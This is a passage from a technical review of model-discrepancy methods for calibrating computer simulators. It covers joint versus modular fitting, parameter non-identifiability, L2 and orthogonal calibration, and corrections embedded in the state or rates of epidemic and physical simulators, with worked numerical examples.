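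The approximation cannot represent changes faster than its shortest wave. The software rescales time to run from −1 to 1 and places the waves on a wider interval, from −L to L, where L is now a boundary factor. With the default m, the shortest wave lasts 10L days, or 15 days if L is 1.5. A weekly cycle therefore needs weekday factors or the periodic covariance function, which has its own set of waves. All the sine waves are zero at the boundary, so the forecaster should include the future dates when rescaling time. Otherwise, the correction may fade because of the boundary rather than the covariance function.

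### Joint, modular and plug-in fitting

The sampler for normal errors fits θ and δ jointly, so its forecasts include the uncertainty in both and any dependence between them. But a poor prior for δ also distorts the estimate of θ. If there is an emulator, the observations can distort it too. *Calibration and Sensitivity* describes an example in which the jointly fitted emulator no longer matched the simulator runs.

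Bayarri, Berger and Liu (2009), in *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models*, address the concern that Bayes' theorem can let a suspect source of information influence the others too much. For computer models, they train the emulator on the simulator runs alone, and only then use the observations to learn θ and δ. Liu and Goudie (2022), in *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularized Bayesian Inference*, extend this approach beyond two modules. They call it cut inference because it cuts the feedback from the suspect part of a model. The statistical software WinBUGS has a cut function for this purpose (*Better together?*, 2017).

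Post-processing also cuts the feedback from δ to θ. The residuals change the correction but not the simulator's forecast, so a team can revise or remove the correction without recalibrating, and a bad prior for δ harms only the correction. But if the first step ignores the discrepancy, its distribution for θ may be too narrow, as in Wutzler's artificial example, and the second step does not widen it.

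Plug-in fitting uses a single best estimate of θ, of the covariance settings, or of both. *Calibration and Sensitivity* describes a common compromise that fixes the covariance settings at their maximum-likelihood values and samples only θ. Fixing these settings usually makes forecast intervals too narrow. Suppose amplitudes of 10, 20 and 40 are equally probable. At a long lead time, the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 20 if the amplitude is fixed at 20, but √((100 + 400 + 1,600)/3) ≈ 26 if the variance is averaged over all three amplitudes.

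Gardner and colleagues compared these choices. Their first step, history matching, discards any θ whose output is more than three standard deviations from an observation. That standard deviation includes a discrepancy variance chosen in advance, so even this modular method needs a defensible discrepancy amplitude. The second step fits the discrepancy for each sampled θ. They also average over the covariance settings by drawing them from their priors and weighting each draw by its likelihood, but few draws get a useful weight when there are many settings.

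In the researchers' first test, a simulator predicted how far a beam bends given the position of a crack in it. The stiffness and crack length were unknown. They added a known discrepancy and noise, trained each method on 13 points and tested it on 200 others. The table gives normalised mean squared errors.

| Method | Error in bending | Error in discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, best θ and best settings | 0.768 | 1.76 |
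| Modular, averaged over θ | 0.765 | 2.29 |
| Modular, averaged over θ and settings | 0.765 | 1.65 |
| Joint | 0.770 | 39.35 |

All four predicted the bending about equally well. The joint fit did so even though its estimate of the discrepancy was at least 17 times worse, because its errors in θ and δ largely cancelled. Its intervals for the bending were also too narrow in places. The plug-in version was overconfident about the discrepancy, and in one region its estimate was more than three standard deviations from the true value. With both kinds of averaging, the true discrepancy stayed within three standard deviations of the estimate.

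A later test used a real five-storey aluminium structure. Gardner and colleagues added masses to the fourth floor and predicted the structure's natural frequencies, using only the modular versions. Averaging over θ and the settings reduced the mean error from 1.33 to 1.21, but the plug-in version had the best average log-likelihood, 234 against 211. The wider intervals from averaging didn't improve the log-likelihood, though the researchers caution that such comparisons are difficult with only ten repeat measurements at each mass. The test masses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 kg lay between the training masses of 0, 0.3 and 0.5 kg, so the test involved only interpolation. Most of the remaining uncertainty about the settings was in the length-scales, which matter more in a forecast.

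## Why parameters and discrepancy are hard to tell apart

Errors in the parameters θ and the discrepancy δ can cancel each other in any simulator, as they did in Gardner and colleagues' beam test, and more data doesn't prevent this.

### Many combinations fit equally well

Suppose that a simulator with parameters θ, plus a discrepancy δ(t), describes reality exactly. Now choose any other parameter value θ′ and define a new discrepancy

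δ′(t) = δ(t) + f(t, θ) − f(t, θ′).

The sum f(t, θ′) + δ′(t) equals f(t, θ) + δ(t) at every t, so both combinations give the observations the same probability. Unlimited data would determine the sum but not how to divide it between f and δ. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) defines it as when the distribution of the observed data doesn't uniquely determine the parameter's value.

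Only the priors can separate the parameters from the discrepancy. In the admissions example, suppose one parameter value leaves residuals of −20 in two neighbouring weeks, and another raises the simulator's output by 10 and leaves residuals of −30 in both. With a discrepancy amplitude of 20, the likelihood is 1.8 times as high for the first value, entirely because the prior on δ makes small discrepancies more probable than large ones. With an amplitude of 60, the ratio falls to 1.08. A forecaster who chooses a very wide prior for δ out of caution therefore learns almost nothing about θ.

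### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied the problem with an invented machine that turns effort x into work. The true amount of work is

ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x),

and the simulator is the straight line f(x, θ) = θx, which ignores friction. The parameter θ has a physical meaning. It is the machine's efficiency at very low effort, where friction hardly matters, and its true value is 0.65. At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work, but the simulator with the true parameter predicts 2.60.

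*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) gives estimates of θ from a fit with no discrepancy term. The table shows them for three ranges of effort, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
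| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the middle column, the true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and almost 7 with 91. More data therefore makes the modeller more confident in a wrong value. The estimate also depends on where the observations lie, because the true curve flattens as effort increases.

Adding a zero-mean Gaussian process for δ gives a more realistic uncertainty for θ, because the posterior distribution is much wider and no longer tightens around a wrong value as data accumulate. But O'Hagan reports that the posterior still misses the true value. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, list average estimates of 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61. Both are further from the true value, 0.65, than the estimates with no discrepancy term over a similar range.

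Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then added knowledge about the shape of the discrepancy. They required δ and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The modeller can condition on slopes as well as values because the two are jointly normal in a smooth Gaussian process. The average estimates rose to 0.641 and 0.638. An engineer who knows that friction losses grow with effort could justify these constraints without knowing the true curve.

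A covariance function can express similar knowledge less strictly. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, a page of course material, uses one for a falling ball:

k(x, x′) = c² (x x′)ʳ exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

The standard deviation of the discrepancy at x is then c xʳ, so under this prior, the simulator's errors tend to be smaller at small x. With r = 2, the typical discrepancy is 16 times as large at x = 4 as at x = 1, compared with a true ratio of 14 in the simple machine.

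More data improved the plain Gaussian process's predictions only inside the observed range. The shape constraints help less with extrapolation than with estimating θ, because they don't specify how δ behaves beyond the last observation. O'Hagan concludes that extrapolation needs good prior knowledge of δ beyond the observed range as well, and calls this "seriously challenging".

### What the estimate of θ converges to

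Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, worked out what a simplified version of the Kennedy–O'Hagan method, with noise-free observations, estimates when the simulator is wrong. Let g(x) = ζ(x) − f(x, θ) be the simulator's error curve for a given θ. As observations fill the range of x, the quadratic term in the likelihood, r(θ)ᵀK⁻¹r(θ), approaches a limit called the squared norm of g. The norm measures how large and how rough the error curve is, and the covariance function determines how much each counts. The estimate converges to the θ that makes the norm of g smallest.

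For the exponential covariance function on a range from x₀ to x₁, the squared norm is

‖g‖² = (1/2a²) [ g(x₀)² + g(x₁)² + ∫ ( ℓ g′(x)² + g(x)²/ℓ ) dx ].

With a short length-scale, the last term dominates and the best θ is close to the least-squares value. With a long one, the slope term dominates, so the best θ makes the error curve as flat as possible. For the simple machine with efforts between 0.2 and 4, the limits are:

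| Length-scale | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | 0.566 |
| 0.1 | 0.564 |
| 1 | 0.554 |
| 10 | 0.539 |
| Very long | 0.536 |

The last value is the true curve's average slope and is close to the 0.535 in the published fits, although those fits used noisy data and uncertain covariance settings. None of these choices gives 0.65, so the estimate depends on the covariance function as well as the machine.

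The norm also explains why the posterior distribution of θ stays wide. The quadratic term has a finite limit, so extra observations eventually stop adding information about θ. With a length-scale of 10, an amplitude of 0.3 and a flat prior on θ, the posterior standard deviation never falls below 0.057. In the fit without a discrepancy term, it shrinks towards zero.

### Why prediction can work when calibration fails

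Predictions are more reliable than parameter estimates because the Gaussian process corrects whatever error the chosen θ leaves. For a fixed θ, it estimates the difference ζ − f from the residuals. As observations fill the range, this estimate approaches the true difference, so adding it to f gives a prediction that approaches ζ. A different θ would require a different correction but lead to the same sum. Tuo and Wu (2017) prove results of this kind for Matérn covariance functions in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, first for noise-free observations and then for noisy ones, where they derive how fast the prediction error shrinks.

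These results apply to targets surrounded by observations. A forecast target lies beyond the last observation, and waiting for more data doesn't close that gap, because each week that adds an observation also moves the target a week ahead.

The table shows the difference for the simple machine. It gives the corrected predictions with the true parameter value and with the published estimate of 0.535. Both sets of predictions use noise-free observations at efforts of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the exponential covariance function with a length-scale of 10.

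| Effort | True work | Prediction with θ = 0.65 | Prediction with θ = 0.535 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.55 | 3.23 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 12.91 | 10.71 |

The choice of θ changes the prediction by less than 0.001 at 1.5, by 0.31 at 6, and by 2.2 at 20.

In this example, the wrong parameter value also extrapolates better to high effort than the true one. The true efficiency applies at low effort, so using it at high effort requires a large negative correction, but the fitted correction fades there. The true value helps most at low effort, where the simulator is nearly correct. At an effort of 0.5, the machine produces 0.317 units of work. The simulator with the true value, θ = 0.65, predicts 0.325, while a line fitted by least squares to efforts between 2 and 6 predicts 0.26.

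### Choosing θ by least squared distance

One remedy is to define the target so that the data do determine it. Tuo and Wu propose L₂ calibration in their 2015 paper. The modeller first fits a flexible curve to the observations without using the simulator, then chooses the θ that minimizes

∫ (ζ(x) − f(x, θ))² dx,

with the fitted curve in place of ζ. Tuo and Wu prove that the estimate converges to the minimizing value at the best possible rate. *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* develops a Bayesian version, which gives a posterior distribution for θ.

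The drawback is that the minimizing value can be far from the physical one. For the simple machine, the minimizing value is 0.566. Li and Xiong's 2022 paper also considers a ball that falls from 8 metres, with a simulator that ignores air resistance. The true gravitational acceleration in this example is 10, but the least-squares value over the first second is 7.41, because a lower acceleration partly makes up for the missing drag.

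*Efficient calibration for imperfect epidemic models* (Sung and Hung, 2020) applies this idea to case counts. Sung and Hung estimate a smooth curve of expected cases, then choose the simulator parameters that bring its output closest to that curve. They prove that when the simulator is imperfect, this estimator varies less from sample to sample than ordinary least squares. They use it to calibrate a simulator of susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people to COVID-19 data from 20 countries, and report basic reproduction numbers and average incubation periods.

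A smaller variance makes the estimates more stable but doesn't bring the value they target closer to the biological value. If transmission changed during the period but the simulator held it constant, the estimated incubation period could absorb part of the error, much as the acceleration of the falling ball did. The study is therefore better evidence about efficient calibration than about whether a correction improves forecasts.

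### Restricting the discrepancy

Plumlee (2017) keeps the joint fit but restricts the discrepancy. It must satisfy

∫ δ(x) ∂f(x, θ)/∂θ dx = 0

for every parameter. The derivative is the change in the simulator's output when the parameter changes slightly. The condition stops δ from absorbing errors that a small change in θ could remove. It is also the condition that holds at the minimum of the squared distance, so this method and L₂ calibration aim at the same kind of target.

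To impose it, the modeller replaces the covariance function k with

k(x, x′) − h(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ h(x′),

where h(x) is the covariance between δ(x) and the integrals that must be zero, and H is the covariance matrix of those integrals. This is the usual formula for conditioning a normal distribution, applied as if someone had observed that the integrals were zero.

In the simple machine, the derivative is x, so ∫ x δ(x) dx must be zero. The true discrepancy is negative at every positive effort, which makes the integral negative, so the prior rules it out. In an epidemic simulator with a free starting level and growth rate, the correction to log cases would have to average zero and have no straight-line trend over the fitted period. The growth rate would have to absorb any such trend, which is useful if the rate was simply wrong but would blur a slowdown that began ten days ago.

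Gu and Wang's scaled Gaussian process (2018) uses a softer restriction. It starts from an ordinary Gaussian process and makes error curves with a large total squared size less probable. This penalty, whose strength is set by λ, adds a term to the squared norm of the error curve g(x). When the amplitude is 1, the term is λ∫g(x)²dx. For the simple machine with a length-scale of 10, the limiting estimate of θ is 0.539 without the penalty, 0.551 when λ is 1 and 0.563 when λ is 10. As λ grows, the estimate approaches the least-squares value of 0.566, so a strong penalty has the same drawback as L₂ calibration.

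Software applies the penalty at a finite set of points, which has the same effect as adding invented residuals of zero, with some noise, at those points. In the admissions example, adding one such residual for last week, with a noise standard deviation of 20, shrinks the correction for the coming week from −12.8 to −10.7. If the simulator has a large and steady error, the penalty removes part of a useful correction unless refitting θ makes up for it.

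Li and Xiong's 2022 method instead fixes the average discrepancy at the true θ over a chosen region. For the simple machine, setting this average to zero over the whole range gives an estimate of 0.574 for θ. Setting it to zero only over efforts up to 1, where friction matters less, gives 0.629. Using the exact average over the whole range gives 0.650, but nobody would know the exact average in practice.

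### A test beyond the training range

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, compare several of these remedies on data from mirrors used to make computer chips. The mirrors reflect less light after heating. The simulator predicts their reflectance from temperature and heating time, with two unknown parameters for diffusion between the mirrors' layers. Li and Xiong had 100 observations, and they trained each method on temperatures up to 400 and tested it on higher ones, up to 500.

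| Method | Root mean squared error | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy–O'Hagan | 0.0303 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal discrepancy | 0.0232 | 60% |
| Bayesian projected calibration | 0.1132 | 0% |
| Fixed-average discrepancy | 0.0276 | 100% |
| Fixed-average discrepancy with an extra nonlinear term | 0.0109 | 100% |

The Kennedy–O'Hagan method gave nearly flat posterior distributions but had better coverage than the orthogonal and projected methods, which gave narrow ones. The orthogonal method was more accurate on average, but its intervals missed 40% of the observations. Using an assumption to separate the parameters from the discrepancy can make θ look well known and the extrapolation look safer than it is.

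Li and Xiong attribute their new method's success to better recovery of the physical parameters. This is plausible, but the test cannot confirm it because the true values are unknown. The target for θ does not seem to explain why projected calibration failed, because the orthogonal method has a similar target and had about a fifth of the error. The methods may also differ in how they extend the correction to higher temperatures. The comparison uses a single split of one data set, which the researchers had to modify for confidentiality.

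They also tested parameter recovery on artificial data. In the first example, θ could lie between 1.5 and 3.5. The typical error of the Kennedy–O'Hagan estimate was 0.49 with 11 observations and 0.54 with 61, so more data again did not help. The new method's error was about 0.01. But the true value was 2.5, the midpoint of the allowed range, and the true value was also the midpoint in all their other artificial examples. A method that ignored the data and always chose the midpoint would have had no error. Most of these simulators also contained a quadratic term centred on the true value, which matches the form of the new method's extra term. The mirror result, despite its limits, is therefore stronger evidence for the method.

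### Using the simulator's internal variables

Yuchi, Grosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables*, make the discrepancy depend on quantities that the simulator computes on the way to its output. The model becomes

y = f(x, θ) + δ(ν(x, θ)) + ε,

where ν stands for these intermediate variables.

This could matter a great deal in forecasting. Next month's date always lies outside the data, but next month's simulated hospital occupancy may resemble a level from an earlier wave. If the simulator's error depends on occupancy, for example because people cut their contacts when wards fill up, a correction based on occupancy can draw on the errors observed in that wave. However, the simulator must also forecast occupancy, and an error in that forecast would lead to the wrong correction.

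Yuchi and colleagues tested the method on the binding energies of atomic nuclei, the energies needed to pull them apart. They ran a simulator with 12 calibration parameters at 500 settings for 75 nuclei, and used the measured energies of those nuclei to fit the discrepancy. Of about 70 intermediate variables, 26 had a clear physical meaning. They tried these one at a time, then combined the most useful, and chose two energies that come from the electric repulsion between protons. A scaled Gaussian process with 64 constraint points kept the discrepancy small.

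They then predicted the energies of 885 nuclei. The new method's root mean squared error was 1.59 MeV, compared with 1.82 MeV for the emulator with no discrepancy and 1.80 MeV when they fitted the emulator first and the discrepancy afterwards. Compared with using no discrepancy, the new method reduced the error by about 13% and the modular correction reduced it by only 1%.

The test was fairly large, and many of the nuclei lay outside the range of the training data. But the modular version used intermediate variables too, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of joint fitting with a restricted discrepancy. The researchers did not test a discrepancy based on the ordinary inputs, the numbers of protons and neutrons, so the results don't show how much the intermediate variables contributed.

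The method doesn't always recover physical parameters either. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that in a problem like the simple machine, it would favor a θ that brings the simulator close to the data over the true value, which leaves a one-sided discrepancy. They leave the use of expert knowledge about the discrepancy's direction to future work.

### When a forecaster can ignore the problem

If only the forecast matters, the exact value of θ makes little difference at short lead times, because the correction cancels most of the effect of a change in θ, as it did one week ahead in the admissions example.

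The reply fails once the correction has faded and θ determines the forecast. Suppose an epidemic in a city of one million people has produced 20,000 reported cases, and the simulator has a basic reproduction number of 2. If clinics report 10% of infections, 20% of the city has been infected, but if they report 50%, only 4% has. A flexible discrepancy can make both versions fit the past counts. In a standard epidemic simulator, the number of infectious people peaks when half the city has been infected, which is at 50,000 reported cases in the first version and 250,000 in the second. A survey of antibodies in the population would distinguish the two versions far better than another month of case counts.

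In a second example, O'Hagan uses a wrong simulator to predict a peak. An object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator's temperature curve is θ₁t exp(−θ₂t), but the true curve is 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5). O'Hagan fits the simulator to 91 observations without a discrepancy term.

| Period observed | Estimated time of peak | Estimated peak temperature |
|---|---|---|
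| 0.1 to 1 | 5.00 ± 0.47 | 19.4 ± 1.6 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 3.61 ± 0.13 | 14.8 ± 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 2.52 ± 0.04 | 11.9 ± 0.1 |
| True value | 2.24 | 12.2 |

The first two periods end before the peak, as would the data available to someone forecasting an epidemic's peak. Both fits put the peak much too late and too high, with standard deviations far smaller than the errors. Adding a zero-mean Gaussian process would widen the intervals, but it would probably not move the central forecast far enough, because the residuals from the early rise are small and contain little information about the peak.

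The reply also fails when a team publishes θ as a finding. Suppose two reasonable priors for the discrepancy δ give the same short-range forecasts, but one leads to a reproduction number of 1.5 and the other to 2. In a simple epidemic model, the share of people who must be immune to stop an outbreak is one minus the reciprocal of this number, so the two estimates imply 33% and 50%. A health agency that planned vaccination around the lower figure could vaccinate far too few people, without any sign of a problem in the weekly forecasts. Teams that publish such estimates should repeat the fit under several priors for δ and report the range of results.

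## Corrections placed inside the simulator

An output correction changes a simulator's forecast after the run has finished. A forecaster with access to the code can instead correct the simulation while it runs, so that each later step starts from corrected values. This correction can go into the simulator's state, its equations or one of its rates.

| What the correction changes | Form |
|---|---|
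| Output | y(t) = f(t, θ) + δ(t) + ε(t) |
| State | x(t + 1) = F(x(t)) + δ(t) |
| Equations | dx/dt = h(x) + δ(t) |
| Rate | β(t) = β₀ exp(δ(t)) |

The state x holds the quantities the simulator tracks, such as the numbers of susceptible and infected people. F moves the state forward by one time step, h gives its rate of change, and β₀ is the simulator's own transmission rate. In the last three rows, δ changes how the simulation moves forward, so its effect on the output can build up over time.

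### One low count, three forecasts

In a hypothetical city of one million people, 625,000 are still susceptible. Each week's infections equal the previous week's, times the reproduction number R, times the susceptible share of the population. Last week there were 8,000 infections and the simulator uses R = 2, so it computes 2 × 0.625 × 8,000 = 10,000 infections for this week. Clinics report one infection in ten, so the simulator predicts 1,000 reported cases, but the clinics report 800.

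An output correction multiplies the forecast by 0.8. This week's forecast now matches the data, but the simulation still contains 10,000 infections, which lead to 12,300 next week. The corrected forecast rises from 800 cases to 984, the same 23% growth as without the correction.

A state correction lowers this week's infections to 8,000 and returns the other 2,000 people to the susceptible group. A rate correction does this too, but also lowers R to 1.6, the value that would have produced 8,000 infections. If the output factor stays at 0.8 and R stays at 1.6, the forecasts of reported cases are:

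| Correction | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | 8 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,230 | 1,989 | 2,257 |
| Output | 984 | 1,591 | 1,806 |
| State | 987 | 1,658 | 2,160 |
| Rate | 790 | 704 | 513 |

The output and state corrections give almost the same forecast for next week, because a fifth fewer infections now lead to about a fifth fewer a week later. After that, the state correction moves the epidemic's peak from week 7 to week 8, because fewer early infections leave more people susceptible. The output correction cannot move the peak because it only multiplies the output by a constant. Only the rate correction changes next week's growth substantially.

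Where to make the correction depends on why the count was low. If fewer people went for a test, the infections still happened and only the output needs correcting. If the simulation started with too many infections, the state needs correcting. If people have cut their contacts, the transmission rate needs correcting. One count is not enough to tell which of these happened. A forecaster who mistook a lasting drop in testing for a drop in R would forecast 513 cases at eight weeks instead of 1,806.

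Correcting outputs separately can also produce impossible combinations. Suppose a simulated district has had 12 infections and one death. If one Gaussian process lowers the infections by 9 and another raises the deaths by 3, the corrected forecast has 3 infections and 4 deaths. The forecaster can prevent this by correcting the infections and the share of infected people who die, using a sigmoid to keep the share between 0 and 1. But a simulator that follows people through a dozen stages of illness has many such constraints.

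### Learning the error of a single step

Wilkinson and colleagues place the discrepancy in the simulator's one-step dynamics, partly because data are scarce. They argue that in the Kennedy–O'Hagan framework, a dynamic simulator's discrepancy would be a function from starting conditions to a whole time series, and learning it would take many independent series. A single 180-day series, however, contains 179 one-day steps to learn from.

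Their example is a simulator that computes river flow from rainfall in the Abercrombie catchment in New South Wales. Its state is the depth of water in the soil, groundwater and river stores. The correction to each store is a linear function of the three depths, the rainfall and the potential evaporation, plus independent normal noise. This correction is not a Gaussian process, although the researchers suggest one as an extension.

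The data include only the river flow, so the researchers have to reconstruct the other two stores. They use a particle filter:

1. Start many copies of the simulation, called particles, with different states.

2. Move each particle forward by one day, adding a random draw from the discrepancy.

3. Weight each particle by how probable it makes that day's observation.

4. Draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, and return to step 2.

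The surviving particles give plausible histories of all three stores. The researchers calculate the one-step errors in these histories, fit the linear correction to those errors by least squares, and run the filter again with the new correction. They repeat this until the estimates settle.

The correction was trained on 180 days of data from 1975. The forecasts were scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the absolute error to probability forecasts. The table shows the CRPS as a skill score, where 100% means a forecast is perfect and 0% means it does no better than a fixed forecast based on the average and spread of the observations.

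| Version | 1 day ahead, 1975 | 5 days ahead, 1975 | Test on 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator alone | 73.2% | 73.2% | 60% |
| Noise added at each step | 81.6% | 79.5% | 81.4% |
| Learned correction and noise | 85.0% | 84.5% | 21% |

The 1975 scores come from the training data. In the same months of 1976, forecasts with the learned correction were much worse than those from the uncorrected simulator. Wilkinson and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the discrepancy is largest in storms and the training period contained essentially one large storm. They also found that the form of the discrepancy differed between summer and winter.

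The version with noise alone did well in both years. The noise lets the filter move the simulated stores towards recent measurements, whereas the simulator alone makes the same forecast whatever the latest flow was. The improvement from updating the state was therefore dependable, unlike that from the learned correction. A linear correction keeps growing outside the range of its training data. A zero-mean Gaussian process would return to zero there, so it might have harmed the forecasts less in 1976.

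### Adjusting hidden states in 338 districts

In *On real-time calibrated prediction for complex model-based decision support in pandemics*, McKinley, Williamson and colleagues (2026) correct a COVID-19 simulator with eight age groups in 338 districts of England and Wales. On each simulated day, they add random noise to the hidden states, such as the numbers of exposed, infectious and hospitalised people. The noise has a mean of zero before any limits apply, and its variance increases with the count.

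To keep the states possible, the method adjusts the latest stages of illness first and works backwards. Each adjustment sets limits for the earlier stages, so no district can have more deaths than infections or a negative number of patients.

The noise also introduces the first infections into each district, since the simulator has no mechanism of its own for this. The researchers had tried several other ways to start local outbreaks, but none worked well.

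A particle filter keeps the simulations that agree with reported deaths and hospital data. It also estimates the likelihood of each parameter setting, which is lower if the simulation needs large adjustments to match the data. The researchers use Gaussian processes only to emulate the log-likelihood. They rule out poor parameter settings with this emulator and run new filters on the remaining ones, for ten rounds in total. The discrepancy is new random noise each day, so if the simulator has been too high for three weeks, the discrepancy term cannot project that error forward as a Gaussian process could.

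In a test on an artificial outbreak, the intervals for two-week forecasts contained the true course, and none of the ten rounds ruled out the true parameters. McKinley and colleagues then fitted the model to real data from early 2020 for 315 English districts. With data up to the first lockdown, the model overpredicted deaths in several districts, but another 17 days of data improved the fit substantially. They judge the real forecasts mainly from plots, so it is hard to tell how much the correction helped.

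Because the limits keep counts from falling below zero, the noise tends to raise small counts. For example, if a district has 5 infections and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 5, excluding negative counts raises the average by 1.4. The simulated epidemic then multiplies these extra infections, because each early case leads to more than two others. The deaths and hospital admissions that would reveal the error come later, and the filter cannot use them to revise earlier states. As a result, the simulations were systematically too high. The researchers reduced the problem by estimating a separate start date for the noise in each region, although they think some error remained at district level.

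One run of the filter took 1.7 to 11.6 hours. The longer fit to real data needed 2,500 runs averaging 4.7 hours each, or about 16 months of computing on one machine. The researchers used 250 machines in parallel, which reduces this to a few days. Williamson, McKinley and colleagues (2025), in Part 1 of the same work, argue for embedding the discrepancy partly because models and policies change too quickly in a pandemic for traditional methods. But the embedded version also has to simulate the whole epidemic again whenever new data arrive.

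### Correcting the reproduction number

A rate correction needs far fewer adjustments, because a single curve can change the whole simulated epidemic. Plank, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, describe forecasts from the 2025 winter that work this way. Their simulator draws the number of new infections on day t from a Poisson distribution with mean

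R(t) × Σ g(s) I(t − s),

where I(t − s) is the number of infections s days earlier and g(s) is the share of transmission that happens s days after infection. The logarithm of R has a Gaussian process prior with mean zero, a Matérn 5/2 covariance function, an amplitude of 0.1 and a length-scale of 30 days. Before the model sees any data, R therefore has a 95% range of 0.82 to 1.22. The infections lead to reported cases and hospital admissions after a delay, with a fixed factor for each day of the week.

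Plank and colleagues fitted the model with a particle filter of 100,000 particles. They set the amplitude and length-scale by hand to get a good visual fit, because estimating them would have added too much computation for weekly use.

In the forecast, R drifts back towards 1, the value at which infections stay level. If R is 1.2 today, the forecast based on that value alone is 1.17 in two weeks and 1.11 in four. The number of infections still reflects the changes that have already happened, so a missed slowdown doesn't cause the implausible rebound that can occur when an output correction fades.

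The table gives results for 20 weekly rounds of forecasts up to 28 days ahead. The CRPS uses logarithms of the counts, so it measures relative error, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast target | Mean CRPS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 0.25 | 60.9% | 99.5% |
| COVID-19 hospital admissions | 0.39 | 61.1% | 97.7% |
| Influenza hospital admissions | 0.45 | 62.7% | 99.6% |
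| RSV hospital admissions | 0.32 | 68.5% | 98.2% |

The intervals were too wide for every target. The forecasts were worst when growth was changing quickly. They lagged behind the rise in COVID-19 at the start of the season, and a forecast made around the June influenza peak was too high and very uncertain. The model cannot predict a change in trend before it begins to appear in the data. Late revisions, which mostly raised recent COVID-19 case counts, probably also biased the case forecasts downwards.

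Plank and colleagues do not compare the Gaussian process with a simpler prior for R. The epiforecasts software guide *latent processes* lists several alternatives for growth rates, including a random walk and an autoregressive process. A comparison would be useful because Gaussian process priors require significantly more computation than a random walk, according to *Gaussian Process Priors with Markov Properties for Effective Reproduction Number Inference* (2025).

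Past waves may help to predict turning points. The COVID-19 waves of 2022–2023 did not follow the seasons, but their growth rates changed in similar ways from wave to wave. *Leveraging regularity in COVID-19 growth rate dynamics for epidemic wave forecasting* (Shin, Paireau and Cauchemez, 2026) used as few as two past waves to build a prior for the shape of the growth-rate curve, and updated the forecast as new data arrived. For forecasts 14 days ahead, this improved the weighted interval score by 27% to 61% over baseline models. The score penalises wide intervals and observations that fall outside them.

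They also used Gaussian processes to smooth the data and estimate current growth. On simulated data, this method had a 41% lower root mean squared error than a popular traditional technique. Their forecasting method has no mechanistic simulator, so its results are evidence that growth rates can be predictable, but only indirect evidence that correcting a simulator's rate would work. A modeller could put a similar prior on the transmission rate inside a simulator.

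### Gaussian process terms in differential equations

Thorat and Nayek (2026), in *Machine learning assisted state prediction of misspecified linear dynamical system*, add an unknown force η(t) to the equations of a vibrating structure:

q″ + Ξq′ + Ω²q + η(t) = p(t).

Here q describes how far the structure moves in each of its main patterns of vibration, Ξ contains the damping, Ω contains the natural frequencies and p is the known load. The force η represents any physics missing from the equations, and each of its components has a Gaussian process prior.

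If the force has an exponential covariance function with length-scale ℓ, its value after a time step Δ is exp(−Δ/ℓ) times its current value, plus new noise. The simulator can therefore treat the force as part of its state, along with position and velocity. A Kalman filter, which is exact for linear systems with normal errors, estimates all three together. Its computing time grows linearly with the number of time steps rather than cubically.

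In one test, the simulator neglected a beam's shear deformation, which the artificial data included. Estimating the missing force reduced the squared error in the reconstructed motion by more than 99%, even with 5% measurement noise. However, the filter had measurements throughout this period. The estimated force depended only on time, so it could not be reused under a different load. Thorat and Nayek therefore trained a neural network to predict the force from the beam's current motion and added the network to the equations. This also greatly reduced the errors under new loads, but by less when the measurements were noisier. All five of their case studies used simulated structures.

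Martinelli, Sinelnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Mixed-Effect ODEs with Gaussian Processes*, make the Gaussian processes depend on the state from the start. For patient i, the equation is

dx/dt = f₀(x) + gᵢ(x),

where f₀ is common to all patients and gᵢ is specific to one. Solving the equations again for every candidate f₀ and gᵢ would be slow. The researchers instead fit a smooth curve to each patient's data and penalise differences between its slope and the slope that the equations imply. They report better predictions of individual trajectories than strong alternatives. In the main version, Gaussian processes replace the mechanistic equations entirely, but a semi-mechanistic variant is closer to a correction.

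### Hidden states that drift

Internal corrections also make it harder to separate parameters from discrepancy. In the city example, infections level off if a correction lowers R from 2 to 1.6 while 625,000 people are susceptible, or if R stays at 2 and only 500,000 are susceptible. Case counts depend on the product of R and the susceptible share, so both versions fit the same counts. If the correction later fades, infections in the first version start to grow by about a quarter each week. This growth does not occur in the second version, which has no correction.

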